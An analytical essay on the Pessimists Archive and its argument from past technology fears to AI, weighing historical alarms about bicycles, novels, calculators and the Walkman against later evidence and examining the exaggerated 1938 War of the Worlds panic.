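# The Pessimists Archive and the Argument from Past Technology Fears to AI

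## What is the Pessimists Archive, and who makes it?

The Pessimists Archive is an online collection of old newspaper and magazine pieces expressing worry about things that were then new, such as the bicycle, the novel, the telephone and the Walkman. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, publishes it as a website, a newsletter and a social media feed. One item is a full page from a 1906 *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* about chauffeur's wrist, "Typewriter Back and Telephone Ear". According to the newsletter, the page opened with a list of "ailments caused by new inventions" as evidence that progress was adding to people's physical burdens. The newsletter attributed such worries to a "hypochondria" that goes with modern life and added that this felt very familiar.

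Much of the collection consists of dated items like this from real newspapers, raising alarms that seem odd today about machines we now take for granted. But at least one of the paper's three complaints may have been partly justified. Drivers in 1906 started their engines with a hand crank that could kick back and break the wrist, and surgeons still use the term "chauffeur's fracture".

### From a Twitter feed to a newsletter

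The project began as a Twitter feed. Jason Feifer, the editor-in-chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, came across it in 2016. He described it in the Charles Koch Foundation's profile *Pessimists Archive* (2019) as "snippets of newspaper articles from the 1800s about people yelling about bicycles". It seemed to him like something he had made in a parallel universe. He contacted the man who ran the feed, and the two planned a podcast with the same name and subject.

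That man was Anslow. Feifer credited him at the end of the first episode (*Wearing a Walkman Was Illegal*) with creating Pessimists Archive and editing the episode. Elsewhere, he is listed as "curator" on The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow* page and "author" on Freethink's *Louis Anslow* page. Stephen McBride calls him the "founder" in *New Podcast*, an interview for the Rational Optimist Society. The site also invites readers to send in clippings.

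On the podcast, an actor read old articles aloud while Feifer interviewed historians and, where he could find them, people who had been there. By March 2019 the show had covered 16 topics. Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that he had decided early on to cover only things that are "totally settled" today, ideally ones listeners have no idea anyone ever objected to. The umbrella was a favourite; London coach drivers had disliked it because rain brought them fares. Feifer said others had to talk him into the episode on vaccination, which broke his rule because people still argue about it.

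James McWilliams, a historian at Texas State University, reviewed the show for The American Scholar in *Pessimists and Progress*. He found it funny and deeply researched, and he praised the bicycle episode for taking the early worriers seriously, since they could not have known what such speeds would do to the body. But he thought Feifer too often treated technological change as proof of inevitable progress and picked "too much low hanging fruit", such as the belief that novels made readers listless.

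The podcast was called Pessimists Archive for about four years. Feifer wrote in *I made changes. It was scary. Here's what I learned!* that fans kept recommending it to friends who refused to try it because it sounded "like a bummer". He hired consultants, who surveyed the audience and offered listeners $50 gift cards for phone interviews. Many listeners said the name had led them to expect a show that would make them feel bad. They also said they listened because it made them feel more resilient about the future, which surprised Feifer, who had thought of it as a history show. He renamed it Build for Tomorrow in January 2021. Apple's listing for *Build For Tomorrow* shows 62 episodes between 2016 and 2023. Feifer announced a new show in the last episode, dated 14 March 2023.

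Anslow kept the old name for his side of the work. The first post of the Pessimists Archive (2020) newsletter went out on 28 December 2020, a few weeks before Feifer's change, under the line "Fears about old things when they were new". Many of the early posts were roundups of clippings. By March 2026 the newsletter had run to about 120 posts, and the pace had slowed. Anslow published five posts between January and 10 November 2026, three of which tie an old story to AI. In March he compared New York's move to ban AI legal advice with an earlier move against free legal advice on the radio. In June he compared the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws in software, with a scare over SATAN, a 1990s program that also looked for them. The October post, whose subtitle ends "Remind you of anything?", went back to a 1976 computer proof that divided mathematicians.

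### How an entry is made

The archive sorts its clippings by technology and year. The menu is a row of small pictures, including a bicycle, a book, a block of ice, a radio, a skateboard, a pager and a saxophone.

A typical Pessimists Archive entry concerns a page from the *San Francisco Examiner*. It opens with a general sentence saying that people blamed the bicycle for insanity, ruined local economies and the loss of women's morals. The rest of the entry is the name of the newspaper, the date (Sunday, 3 July 1898), the page number (31), a link to the clip in a newspaper database and an image of the clip. The reference is a strength, because anyone can check that the *Examiner* printed the piece. But the entry doesn't summarize the article, name its author or say whether bicycles went on to do any of these things. The reader also sees the general statement about bicycle fears before any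 of the 1898 text.

The excerpts on social media are even shorter, often a single passage and a note of how old it is. In November 2025 the Pessimists Archive account posted a remark Henry Colburn made 193 years earlier, that "posterity smile at the ineptitude of the preceding age" for rejecting things that later became familiar. Pessimists Aloud, a series of audio readings, presents whole articles with links to the sources. The articles include a 1908 piece on "Aeroplane Face" and an 1878 *New York Times* complaint that Thomas Edison had invented too many things.

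The newsletter has room for more of the story, and it covers more than technophobia. Some posts concern predicted harm, while others concern forecasts that a product would fail. One of the most popular reprints a 1987 headline from the *Bismarck Tribune* about students leaving computing as the "fad fades". Other posts cover the unpopularity of the moon landing, attempts by telephone companies to stop internet calls, and the singer Ozzy Osbourne. Someone who thought home computers would not sell misjudged the market, which is a different mistake from thinking they would hurt somebody. The first kind of mistake seems unlikely to have much bearing on warnings about AI, since hardly anyone now worries that AI will fail to catch on.

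The About page has no rule for selecting material. It is unclear from the page whether Anslow searches for all coverage of a technology or only alarmed coverage, and there is no provision for warnings that came true. Feifer has stated the clearest selection rule of anyone connected with the project, but that rule applied to the podcast. Feifer also described the podcast as being about "how naysayers throughout history are proven wrong", which would leave little room for naysayers who were right.

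The podcast was sometimes fairer than its description suggested. The first episode was about a New Jersey town that banned headphones in the street, and Feifer reported that a 15-year-old boy in a nearby town had died after walking into traffic with a Walkman on. He admitted on air that he would have liked "a cleaner version of this history". The death gave listeners something to weigh against the jokes, which a clipping and a date alone do not provide.

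A newer collection, Krystian Łukasik's *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026), instead gathers press items in which writers promised that some new technology would cure a social, political or moral problem. Łukasik published it as a dataset, with documentation and with a summary and descriptive data for each record, so that other researchers can reuse it. It is also curated, and it shows how easily one can draw the opposite lesson from the same newspapers, that people have always expected too much of machines.

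### Aims and supporters

The Pessimists Archive describes itself as a project to educate people about technophobia and moral panics and to archive their history. Its central belief is that looking back at old fears is "the best antidote to fear of the new". Feifer used the same sentence in the first podcast episode in 2016, Anslow's newsletter opened with it in 2020, and it is still on the site. The About page also makes a stronger claim, that *only* by looking back can people debate new technologies rationally, without falling into moral panic or "incumbent protectionism".

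The second of those phrases refers to established businesses that present a threat to their income as a threat to the public. Feifer's favourite case is a felt-hat seller whom a reporter interviewed in 1896. Cyclists were buying caps instead, so the hatter proposed a law requiring every cyclist to buy two felt hats a year. Anslow's posts on internet telephony and on artificial ice, which the natural ice trade attacked as unnatural, have the same theme. This part of the project's case does not depend on anyone having been foolish, since the hatter understood that bicycles were reducing his sales.

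Feifer thought the fears also did damage. He told Boulder Weekly, in *'Build For Tomorrow'*, that seeing danger where there is none "genuinely slows innovation". He made less sweeping claims about some technologies, and accepted that the effect of television on politics was still an open question.

Anslow has taken sides on AI in his own name, in Daily Beast opinion pieces with headlines such as "The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington" (March 2024) and "The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI" (September 2023). In *Luddite Populism*, a conversation with Rob Tracinski, he argued that false nostalgia feeds illiberal politics on both left and right. His interview with McBride, however, was about the one AI fear he thinks deserves serious attention.

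The firmest evidence about funding comes from the podcast's closing credits. In the 2020 episode *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 30 What Will We Fear Next*, Feifer thanked the Charles Koch Institute for supporting the show "in part". The institute, founded by the American industrialist Charles Koch, was then inviting proposals from people who wanted to encourage innovation. That credit predates the separation of Feifer's show from Anslow's archive, and it does not settle who funds the website now. The Pessimists Archive thanks its present supporters for "encouraging and defending technological progress", but does not name them in the text. None of this makes the clippings less genuine, but it does mean that the people who choose them, and at least one funder of the work, wanted readers to come away more favourable to new technology.

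### Moral panics, reference classes and base rates

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat that set it off. One of Feifer's examples is Mayor La Guardia of New York taking a sledgehammer to pinball machines, which people blamed for juvenile delinquency. Nobody can call an alarm disproportionate without some idea of how large the threat was, so using the term requires an inquiry into the threat first, and a newspaper's shrill tone is not enough to justify it.

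Amy Orben, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has described how such alarms repeat. While finishing a thesis on social media and teenagers, she found a 1941 article in the *Journal of Pediatrics* about children addicted to radio crime serials. It seemed to her like the conversation she had been having for three years. She described the pattern to Feifer roughly as follows. A new technology changes the behaviour of a group that adults think of as vulnerable, usually children, and people connect the change to some larger worry of the day. The press takes it up, voters press politicians to act, and politicians like having a simple culprit. Scientists then receive funding but work too slowly to give a firm answer, and the public moves on to the next device before they can agree. Orben calls this the Sisyphean cycle of technology panic, after the figure in Greek myth who had to push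 the same boulder uphill for ever. She proposes collecting data five or ten years earlier, before anyone is excited, rather than telling people not to worry.

A reference class is the group of past cases that someone compares a new case with to judge how it will turn out. A couple about to open a restaurant might look at every restaurant that opened in their city over the past ten years. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that turned out a given way. If 40 of 100 such restaurants closed within three years, the base rate of closing in that time is 40 percent. A different class, such as only the restaurants on the same street, may give a different base rate, and arithmetic can't settle which class is the right one.

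Feifer reasoned this way without using the terms. He told the Charles Koch Foundation, "If they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too". His reference class is past critics of new technology, and he thinks a large share of them were wrong. He gave Boulder Weekly a second version with a different reference class, saying that modern human behaviour goes back about 50,000 years, so it is "statistically unlikely" that everything changes in the short stretch we live in. The first argument concerns how often critics are right and the second how often the world is transformed, so a person could accept either one and reject the other.

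AI came up in the project well before ChatGPT. For the 2020 episode, Feifer asked two guests what would alarm people in five to ten years that hardly anyone was thinking about yet. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation and a professed optimist, put AI first. So did Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who had spent that morning typing questions to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Both were right that AI would alarm people. Roose also saw some value in worrying, because he thought years of complaints about Facebook and Twitter would make the builders of the next social networks deal with hate speech sooner. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng have all praised the Pessimists Archive, the last two in connection with fears about AI. Whether its clippings bear on those fears depends on what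 we can learn about a new technology from a collection like this.

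## What was feared about bicycles, novels, calculators and the Walkman, and what followed?

Critics of a new technology usually made more than one complaint about it. In the 1890s a single article could warn that cycling would ruin a woman's looks and that it would stop her having children. Either claim could be true without the other, so counting how often the critics were right means checking each claim separately. It also helps to read the full text, because a headline may leave out the part that later evidence can test.

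### Bicycles

The best-known medical warning was about "bicycle face". Writers said that the strain of balancing and hours of grimacing would exhaust a rider's nerves and disfigure her face. *Bicycle face* (Bartholomew, MacKrill and Bartholomew, 2026), a short history in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, credits the term to Arthur Shadwell, a British physician who wrote about the "hidden dangers of cycling" in the *National Review* in February 1897. But the *Literary Digest* of 7 September 1895, in a passage reproduced in Racing Nellie Bly's *Doctors Triggered Victorian Bicycle Face*, had already mentioned an "alleged" bicycle face that English medical papers had discovered. Shadwell claimed to have invented the name, so he may have used it somewhere earlier.

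The blog Fit Is a Feminist Issue quotes his advice to women against "attempting a novel and peculiar experiment with their precious persons". The risks he named included internal inflammation, exhaustion and appendicitis. Arabella Kenealy, a British physician and anti-feminist, wrote in the *Nineteenth Century* in April 1899 that vigorous riding could give women masculine features and endanger their ability to bear children. Other writers warned of bicycle heart, bicycle eye, bicycle hump and bicycle throat, and of "cyclemania", a supposed psychosis that made people ride until they collapsed.

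Many doctors doubted all this at the time. The *American Medico-Surgical Bulletin* treated bicycle face as a fad in 1895. The New York *Medical Record* called for statistics showing harm to female riders, and said readers should be sceptical of Shadwell without them. Sarah Hackett Stevenson, the first woman to join the American Medical Association, thought the expression was no different from that of a straining swimmer. According to *Beware of Bicycle Face* in ENT & Audiology News, she also told women that it went away once they could ride well.

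It is hard to tell how many people believed in the condition. The University of Auckland's *Victorian women's 'bicycle face' scare* (2026), a summary of the journal article, describes New Zealand newspapers as "filled" with bicycle face and related ailments from 1895 to the First World War. But for bicycle face alone, Bartholomew and colleagues report only 13 articles in 1895, 27 in 1896 and a peak of 30 in 1897. That peak is about one article every twelve days across the national library's entire digitized newspaper collection, and some of the mentions in those years were comic verse. The count leaves out the other ailments, but it suggests a running topic of gossip more than a national panic.

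No later evidence supports bicycle face, and later evidence links cycling to healthier hearts. *Association between active commuting and incident cardiovascular disease, cancer, and mortality* (Celis-Morales et al., 2017) followed about 263,000 British adults, roughly half of them women. Those who cycled to work had a 41 percent lower risk of dying during the study than those who drove or took public transport. Healthier people may choose to cycle, so cycling probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but such a result would be unlikely if cycling commonly damaged hearts.

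The evidence on Kenealy's warning about childbearing is a little more complicated. *A Prospective Cohort Study of Physical Activity and Time to Pregnancy* (Wise et al., 2012) followed about 3,600 Danish women who were trying to conceive. Moderate activity, which included leisurely cycling, was associated with slightly faster conception. Among women who were not overweight, those who did five or more hours a week of vigorous exercise, such as running or fast cycling, were about a third less likely to conceive in any given month than those who did none. This gives some support to a narrow claim about hard exercise of many kinds, but none to the idea that bicycles make women infertile.

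Early bicycles did pose a serious physical danger. A penny-farthing rider sat above a very large front wheel with poor brakes, and a sudden stop could throw him head first over the handlebars. Riders called this "taking a header", and the machine became known as the "widow maker". Manufacturers largely solved the problem in the later 1880s with the "safety" bicycle, which had two wheels of similar size and a chain drive. Collisions continued, and in the 1890s "Death by the Wheel" became a heading in obituary columns.

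Critics also feared that women on bicycles would be harder to control. Eliza Lynn Linton, a British writer and early anti-feminist, thought the chief danger of cycling was the "intoxication which comes with unfettered liberty". Others worried that the saddle and the motion of pedalling would arouse women sexually and corrupt their morals. Bartholomew and colleagues argue that bicycle face had less to do with health than with men's wish to keep women in their traditional place.

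Linton was broadly right about what would happen. Susan B. Anthony, the American campaigner for women's votes, said in 1896 that the bicycle had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world. She was exaggerating, and changes in law, schooling and work surely mattered more in the long run, but both women thought the bicycle was making women freer, though only Anthony welcomed it. The new freedom had limits. Commonplace's *How Bicycles Liberated Women in Victorian America* describes Katherine Towle Knox, a Black cyclist from Boston who joined the League of American Wheelmen in 1893, a year before it formally barred Black members.

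Most of the medical alarm about cycling led to advice rather than laws. In 1897, an editor at the *Golden Bay Argus* in New Zealand urged women to obey the "universal mandate of the medical profession" against excessive cycling, though the *Medical Record* had shown that the profession had no such mandate.

### Novels

The alarm about novels lasted much longer and came from more eminent people. In April 2025, the Pessimists Archive ran a post headlined "Thomas Jefferson Hated Kids Reading Novels", about his 1818 letter to Nathaniel Burwell, who had asked him about the education of girls. Jefferson complained of an "inordinate passion" for novels and of the time lost to them. He called them a poison that left the reader with "a bloated imagination, sickly judgment, and disgust towards all the real businesses of life". But the headline oversimplifies his view. He made exceptions for some fiction,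 including Maria Edgeworth's tales, because he thought it stayed close to real life and taught useful morals.

German writers had by then been arguing for decades about *Lesesucht*, or reading addiction. Johann Gottfried Hoche, a clergyman, compared the habit to a contagious fever in a book of letters on the subject published in 1794. Karl Gottfried Bauer had warned three years earlier that sitting still for hours while the imagination ran wild would upset the digestion and weaken the nerves. Critics worried most about women, servants and the young, who they thought read for excitement and neglected their duties. Austria banned lending libraries at the end of the 1790s, though its government feared revolutionary ideas at least as much as daydreaming.

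People also feared that readers would copy what they read. In the *Rambler* in 1750, Samuel Johnson wrote that the new realistic fiction was read mainly by "the young, the ignorant, and the idle", who took it as a guide to conduct, and he concluded that novelists should be careful about making vice attractive. The fear became much more urgent after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, whose hero kills himself over a woman he cannot marry. Young men dressed in Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. In 1775 Leipzig's city council banned both the book and the costume at the request of the university's theologians.

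Contemporaries linked several deaths to *Werther*, including that of Christel von Lassberg, who drowned in Weimar in 1778, reportedly with a copy in her pocket. A few such cases can't show that the book raised the number of suicides, since some of its many readers would have died by suicide anyway. Nobody kept the figures needed to tell whether it did.

Researchers have since tested whether publicizing a suicide leads to more suicides. *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (Phillips, 1974) found that suicides rose after newspapers reported a suicide on the front page, and named this the Werther effect. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined 20 studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 percent in the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Both papers concern reports of real deaths, and a novel might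 have a different effect.

The closest test of whether fiction can lead to copycat suicides comes from television. Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, studied a German drama series about a student's suicide, broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982. Suicides by the method in the series rose after the first broadcast, by as much as 175 percent among males aged 15 to 19, and rose again, less steeply, after the repeat. The second rise makes coincidence less likely. I am reluctant to infer much from this about novels in general, but the Leipzig theologians' basic worry, that a sympathetic fictional suicide could lead some vulnerable people to copy it, was reasonable.

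Later research points against Jefferson's charge that novels spoil the mind for serious reading. *To Read or Not to Read* (Mol and Bus, 2011) combined 99 studies covering about 7,700 children and students. The studies measured leisure reading mostly with checklists of authors and titles, and those who read more had larger vocabularies and better comprehension. The link grew stronger with age. Time with books accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in spoken language skill in the preschool years and about 34 percent by university.

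These are correlations, and children who find reading easy will read more. Mol and Bus think the influence runs both ways. Experiments test cause more directly, but their evidence is weaker. *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) pooled 14 experiments and found that people who had just read fiction did very slightly better on tests of understanding other people. None of these studies measures a "bloated imagination", and nobody has compared novels with the activities Jefferson would have preferred for the girls, but the evidence makes lasting damage to the intellect look improbable.

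Bauer's warning about the body is partly sound, because long hours of sitting are associated with earlier death. In *Does physical activity attenuate, or even eliminate, the detrimental association of sitting time with mortality?*, Ekelund and colleagues (2016) pooled data on more than a million adults and found that an hour or more of moderate exercise a day appeared to remove the extra risk. The risk is tied to sitting, so it would have applied to readers of sermons as much as to readers of romances.

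### Calculators

The evidence on calculators is far better, because researchers began running classroom comparisons almost as soon as calculators became cheap. The results also interest people outside mathematics teaching who now compare calculators with chatbots in schools.

In April 1986 a small group of teachers protested outside the Washington hotel where the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics was meeting. One of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma, led the protest (Rothman, 1986, *Math*, *Education Week*). The teachers objected to a policy, which the council refined at that meeting, of bringing calculators into mathematics lessons "at all levels". They said this could weaken young children's mathematical education.

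Saxon's argument was more precise than the sign. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that children need a lot of dull practice to acquire a sense of number, and that a child given a calculator too early will treat it as "a magic box" and resist the practice. Children who don't acquire that sense at the right age, he said, "will always be crippled". He accepted calculators in high school and perhaps in junior high. He also sold back-to-basics textbooks, which gave him a commercial reason to favour drill, although some teachers credited those books with large gains in test scores.

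Some heads of state school systems agreed with the protesters. In 1988 the council asked the heads to endorse calculators for all students, and *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988) reports that the request set off the longest debate of their annual meeting. H. Dean Evans of Indiana suggested that schools should do better at mathematics and memory drills. Parents feared that their children would become permanently dependent on calculators. People were mostly arguing about something schools had not yet done, since Marilyn Suydam of Ohio State University estimated that only 20 to 50 percent of elementary classes used calculators to any extent.

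Suydam reviewed 75 studies in 1982 and found that children taught with calculators did at least as well as others on mathematics tests. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, then applied a newer method, meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. The usual scale is the effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). An effect size of 0.2 would move an average pupil up about eight places in a class of 100.

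Ray Hembree collected 529 measured effects of calculator use from 79 research reports and published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Aimee Ellington did a similar analysis in 2003 with 54 studies, many of them on graphing calculators. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), written for an English education charity, compares the two analyses. In the results, a positive number means that pupils who used calculators did better.

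| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, in tests without calculators | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation, in tests with calculators | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33 studies) | +0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 (56 studies) | +0.20 (12 studies) |

The first row is relevant to Saxon's warning. Pupils who had learned with calculators and then had to work without them were, on average, no worse at arithmetic, or slightly better. The much larger numbers in the second row matter little here, since nobody doubted that calculators help people calculate.

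Hembree and Dessart found one bad result, in Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where seven studies showed an effect of −0.15 on paper-and-pencil skills. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade "appears to damage students' basic skills". The analysis covered many grades and several kinds of skill, so one negative result could have occurred by chance. Brian Smith's later meta-analysis of 24 studies found no significant effect either way in grades four to six.

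But other evidence points to the same age. Hodgen examined the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Year 5 pupils, the English equivalent of Grade 4, scored significantly lower in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned calculators. In Year 9, however, pupils in countries with unrestricted use outscored those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself. A five-year study of English primary schools found lower attainment both where children hardly ever used calculators and where they used them on most days. Together, these results make me think Saxon was probably right that younger children can use calculators too much, and wrong about how much harm it does.

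How teachers use calculators seems to matter a good deal. In England's Calculator-Aware Number project, children had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them mental arithmetic methods and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. In a follow-up, Kenneth Ruthven found that these children had a better grasp of arithmetic than a comparison group. They also used calculators less often, contrary to parents' fears that children would come to depend on them.

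Saxon had said "always", but few studies measured long-term effects. Most studies in Ellington's analysis tested pupils immediately after teaching ended, and too few tested them later for her to draw a conclusion. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) reviewed the longer projects. The English work showed no clear overall effect on later results, while an Australian project found that children with long experience of calculators had a better understanding of number, especially place value.

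In a 2008 draft, a US advisory panel on mathematics considered only 11 studies and found that calculators had "limited to no impact" on calculation, problem solving or understanding. Almost all of those studies were more than 20 years old, according to a press report on the blog Math Panel Watch (2008). The panel asked for more research on fluency and said tests of computation should exclude calculators.

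England went further in 2012, when Elizabeth Truss, then an education minister, announced that calculators would be banned from the national tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. She said pupils were using them "too much too soon". *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (Wired-Gov, 2012) noted that 98 percent of England's ten-year-olds were allowed calculators in mathematics lessons. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) argued that research on primary tests challenged some common beliefs about calculators' effects. Their use in primary schools was still disputed, so it would not have met Feifer's rule of covering only settled questions.

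### The Walkman

Sony released the Walkman on 1 July 1979, and its light headphones soon made it common to listen privately in public. Critics mainly feared that listeners would have accidents because they could not hear traffic, and that people would grow apart if they could not hear each other. Doctors also raised concerns about hearing loss.

The first objection led to laws. After a number of accidents, states including California, Florida, Georgia and Pennsylvania passed or proposed limits on headphones, mostly for drivers and cyclists. Woodbridge, the New Jersey township in Feifer's first episode, also banned people from crossing the street in headphones, with a penalty of a fine and up to 15 days in jail. Pessimists Archive's *The Forgotten War on the Walkman* (2025) describes how Oscar Gross, a retired man from a neighbouring town, put on unplugged headphones in front of a police sergeant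 and crossed the road on the day the ban took effect. A judge fined him $50 and later suspended the fine, which disappointed Gross, who had hoped to go to jail.

Gross meant to take his case to the Supreme Court, but gave up after someone died crossing a street with headphones on. The post calls such a death "the inevitable and unavoidable price of freedom". It accepts the critics' point about danger and disputes only whether the danger justified a ban.

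The best count of such accidents comes from the iPod era. *Headphone use and pedestrian injury and death in the United States* (Lichenstein et al., 2012) used news reports and injury databases to identify 116 cases from 2004 to 2011 in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian wearing headphones, 81 of them fatal. More than half of the vehicles were trains. Two thirds of the victims were under 30, and in 29 percent of cases, reports mentioned a horn or siren sounding before the collision. The number of cases rose from 16 in the first two years to 47 in the last two.

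News reports miss many accidents, especially minor ones, so the true total must be higher. Even so, the 81 reported deaths averaged about ten a year, while traffic killed more than 4,000 American pedestrians annually. The study also had no comparison group. Some of the 81 people would have died without headphones, and more people were wearing them each year.

Experiments on crossing the street while listening to music give mixed results. Schwebel and colleagues (2012), in *Distraction and Pedestrian Safety*, had 138 students cross a simulated street, and vehicles hit those listening to music more often than undistracted students. Neider and colleagues (2010), in *Pedestrians, vehicles, and cell phones*, found that talking on a phone made a difference but music made little. The Woodbridge council seems to have been right that headphones add some risk, though I have seen no evidence that its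 ban prevented an accident.

The warning about hearing was the soundest of the three. Katz and colleagues raised it in a 1982 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Stereo Earphones and Hearing Loss*. Loud sound destroys cells in the inner ear that do not grow back. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends limiting exposure to eight hours a day at 85 decibels, and half as long for every three decibels above that. At 100 decibels, which many portable players could reach, the limit is 15 minutes. A European Union scientific committee estimated in 2008 that 5 to 10 percent of listeners risked permanent hearing loss by playing loud music for more than an hour a day over five years or more.

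The damage has been much harder to find in whole populations. *Change in Prevalence of Hearing Loss in US Adolescents* (Shargorodsky et al., 2010) reported that the share of 12- to 19-year-olds with some hearing loss, most of it slight, rose from 14.9 percent in 1988–1994 to 19.5 percent in 2005–2006, a rise that seemed to fit the doctors' predictions. *Prevalence of Hearing Loss in US Children and Adolescents* (Su and Chan, 2017) added later surveys and found that the figure had fallen back to 15.2 percent by 2009–2010, although portable players were still common.

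In *Association of Portable Music Player Use With Hearing Loss Among Children of School Age in the Netherlands*, Le Clercq and colleagues (2018) compared about 3,100 individual children aged nine to eleven. Those who used players had nearly three times the odds of high-frequency hearing loss. But children who used them on three or more days a week were no worse off than those who used them on one or two, which would be surprising if the players caused the loss. Heavy listening at high volume can certainly damage hearing, but it is uncertain how many people it has harmed.

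Critics used their most colourful language when they accused the Walkman of isolating people. Feifer opened the first podcast episode with the accusation that it turned people into "wind-up non-humans". According to the Pessimists Archive, the philosopher Allan Bloom called the device a "nonstop... masturbational fantasy" in *The Closing of the American Mind* (1987). There, Bloom is describing a boy who does his homework while wearing a Walkman or watching MTV, and his real target is rock music. His complaint about the headphones was that students who wore them could not hear what "the great tradition" had to say. John Zerzan, an anarchist critic of technology, criticised the isolation more directly, seeing in the Walkman a "protective sort of withdrawal" from other people.

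Even Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, thought it would seem rude to listen alone, so the first model had two headphone sockets and a button that let two listeners talk over the music. Buyers mostly ignored these features, and Sony dropped them. Mack Hagood's *What Exactly Was the Walkman* argues that disconnection was at least as much a part of the pleasure as connection. So critics were right that people would use the Walkman to shut others out.

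*Declining Loneliness Over Time* (Clark, Loxton and Tobin, 2015) compared surveys of American college students from 1978 to 2009 and of high school students from 1991 to 2012, and found that loneliness had fallen modestly in both groups. The comparison did not separate Walkman owners from other students, so the Walkman could have made some people lonelier while other things made most people less lonely. One reader replied under the archive's post that today's "ubiquitous earbuds and societal disconnect" proved the critics right. Earbuds are common, but the reader offered no evidence that they caused the disconnect.

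### The claims one by one

In this table, "never tested" means that nobody has measured the thing the critics predicted well enough to judge it.

| Technology | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Riding disfigures women's faces | Not borne out |
| Bicycle | Riding makes women infertile | Not borne out |
| Bicycle | Penny-farthings throw and injure their riders | Borne out |
| Bicycle | Cycling loosens control over women | Borne out, though most people now approve |
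| Bicycle | The saddle corrupts women's morals | Never tested |
| Novel | Novels unfit the mind for serious reading | Not borne out |
| Novel | Long hours of reading harm the body | Partly borne out, for sitting of any kind |
| Novel | Readers copy a fictional suicide | Partly borne out, from television drama |
| Calculator | Pupils in general lose the ability to do arithmetic | Not borne out |
| Calculator | Heavy use at nine or ten weakens basic skills | Partly borne out |
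| Walkman | Headphones endanger people in traffic | Partly borne out |
| Walkman | Loud listening damages hearing | Borne out for heavy users; total harm uncertain |
| Walkman | Listeners shut out the people around them | Borne out |
| Walkman | Private listening makes people lonelier | Never tested |

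## What does it take to show that a past fear was wrong?

Only four of the fourteen claims in that table failed outright, and a failed prediction is not always a false alarm. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that did not occur, and would not have occurred if everyone had ignored the warning. To show that an old fear was a false alarm, we therefore need evidence that people really held it, that the harm did not occur, and that this was for some reason other than people acting on the warning. A newspaper clipping is rarely enough to show any of these by itself.

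### Did people really hold the fear?

A clipping shows that a newspaper printed something on a certain day, but not how many readers agreed or whether the writer was a doctor with evidence, a trader trying to hurt a rival, a crank or a humorist. SciPer's *Groans from Underground* summarizes a piece about underground railways from the comic magazine *Punch*. Scientists had declared the air in the tunnels harmless, so the "Great British Fidget" gave them new worries to investigate, such as that a passenger's heart might palpitate when a green signal turned red, or that the gas carried on top of the trains might expand and explode. Someone who saw those lines today in a cropped image with a date could easily mistake them for real Victorian fears.

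Front-page news can mislead too. On 30 October 1938 CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Part of the broadcast was staged as news bulletins. The *New York Times* reported "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". The *Daily News* also reported, in a headline reproduced by the technology magazine Freethink, that 15 people were in hospital. Researchers later checked claims that hospitals had treated listeners for shock and found them false.

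Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, estimated that six million people heard Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* and that 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed". Neither word means panic, as the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell points out in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*, and even on Cantril's figures four listeners in five were not upset. The audience may also have been much smaller. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, a ratings service found only 2 percent of its respondents listening to Welles, which would be 2.6 million people in a population of 130 million. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, put the number who fled outside at fewer than 50, on a generous reading of recent research.

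These figures measure different things, since a listener can be badly frightened without running into the street. A few people did flee. The Daily Beast's *The ‘War of the Worlds’ Panic Is a Myth* (2015) retells the story of a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to get away from the Martians. But the newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries, even though their reporters were looking for victims, and that is hard to reconcile with a nationwide panic.

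Campbell thinks the story grew because wire services combined scattered anecdotes into reports that most newspapers printed. Newspapers also competed with radio for advertising, and PBS's *The Legend of the War of the Worlds* summarizes an article in which Pooley and Socolow argue that the papers used the broadcast to make radio look untrustworthy. CBS ran a national survey the next day. Its executive Frank Stanton recalled, in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, that most people had not heard the programme and that those who had took it as a prank, though CBS had its own reasons to prefer that answer.

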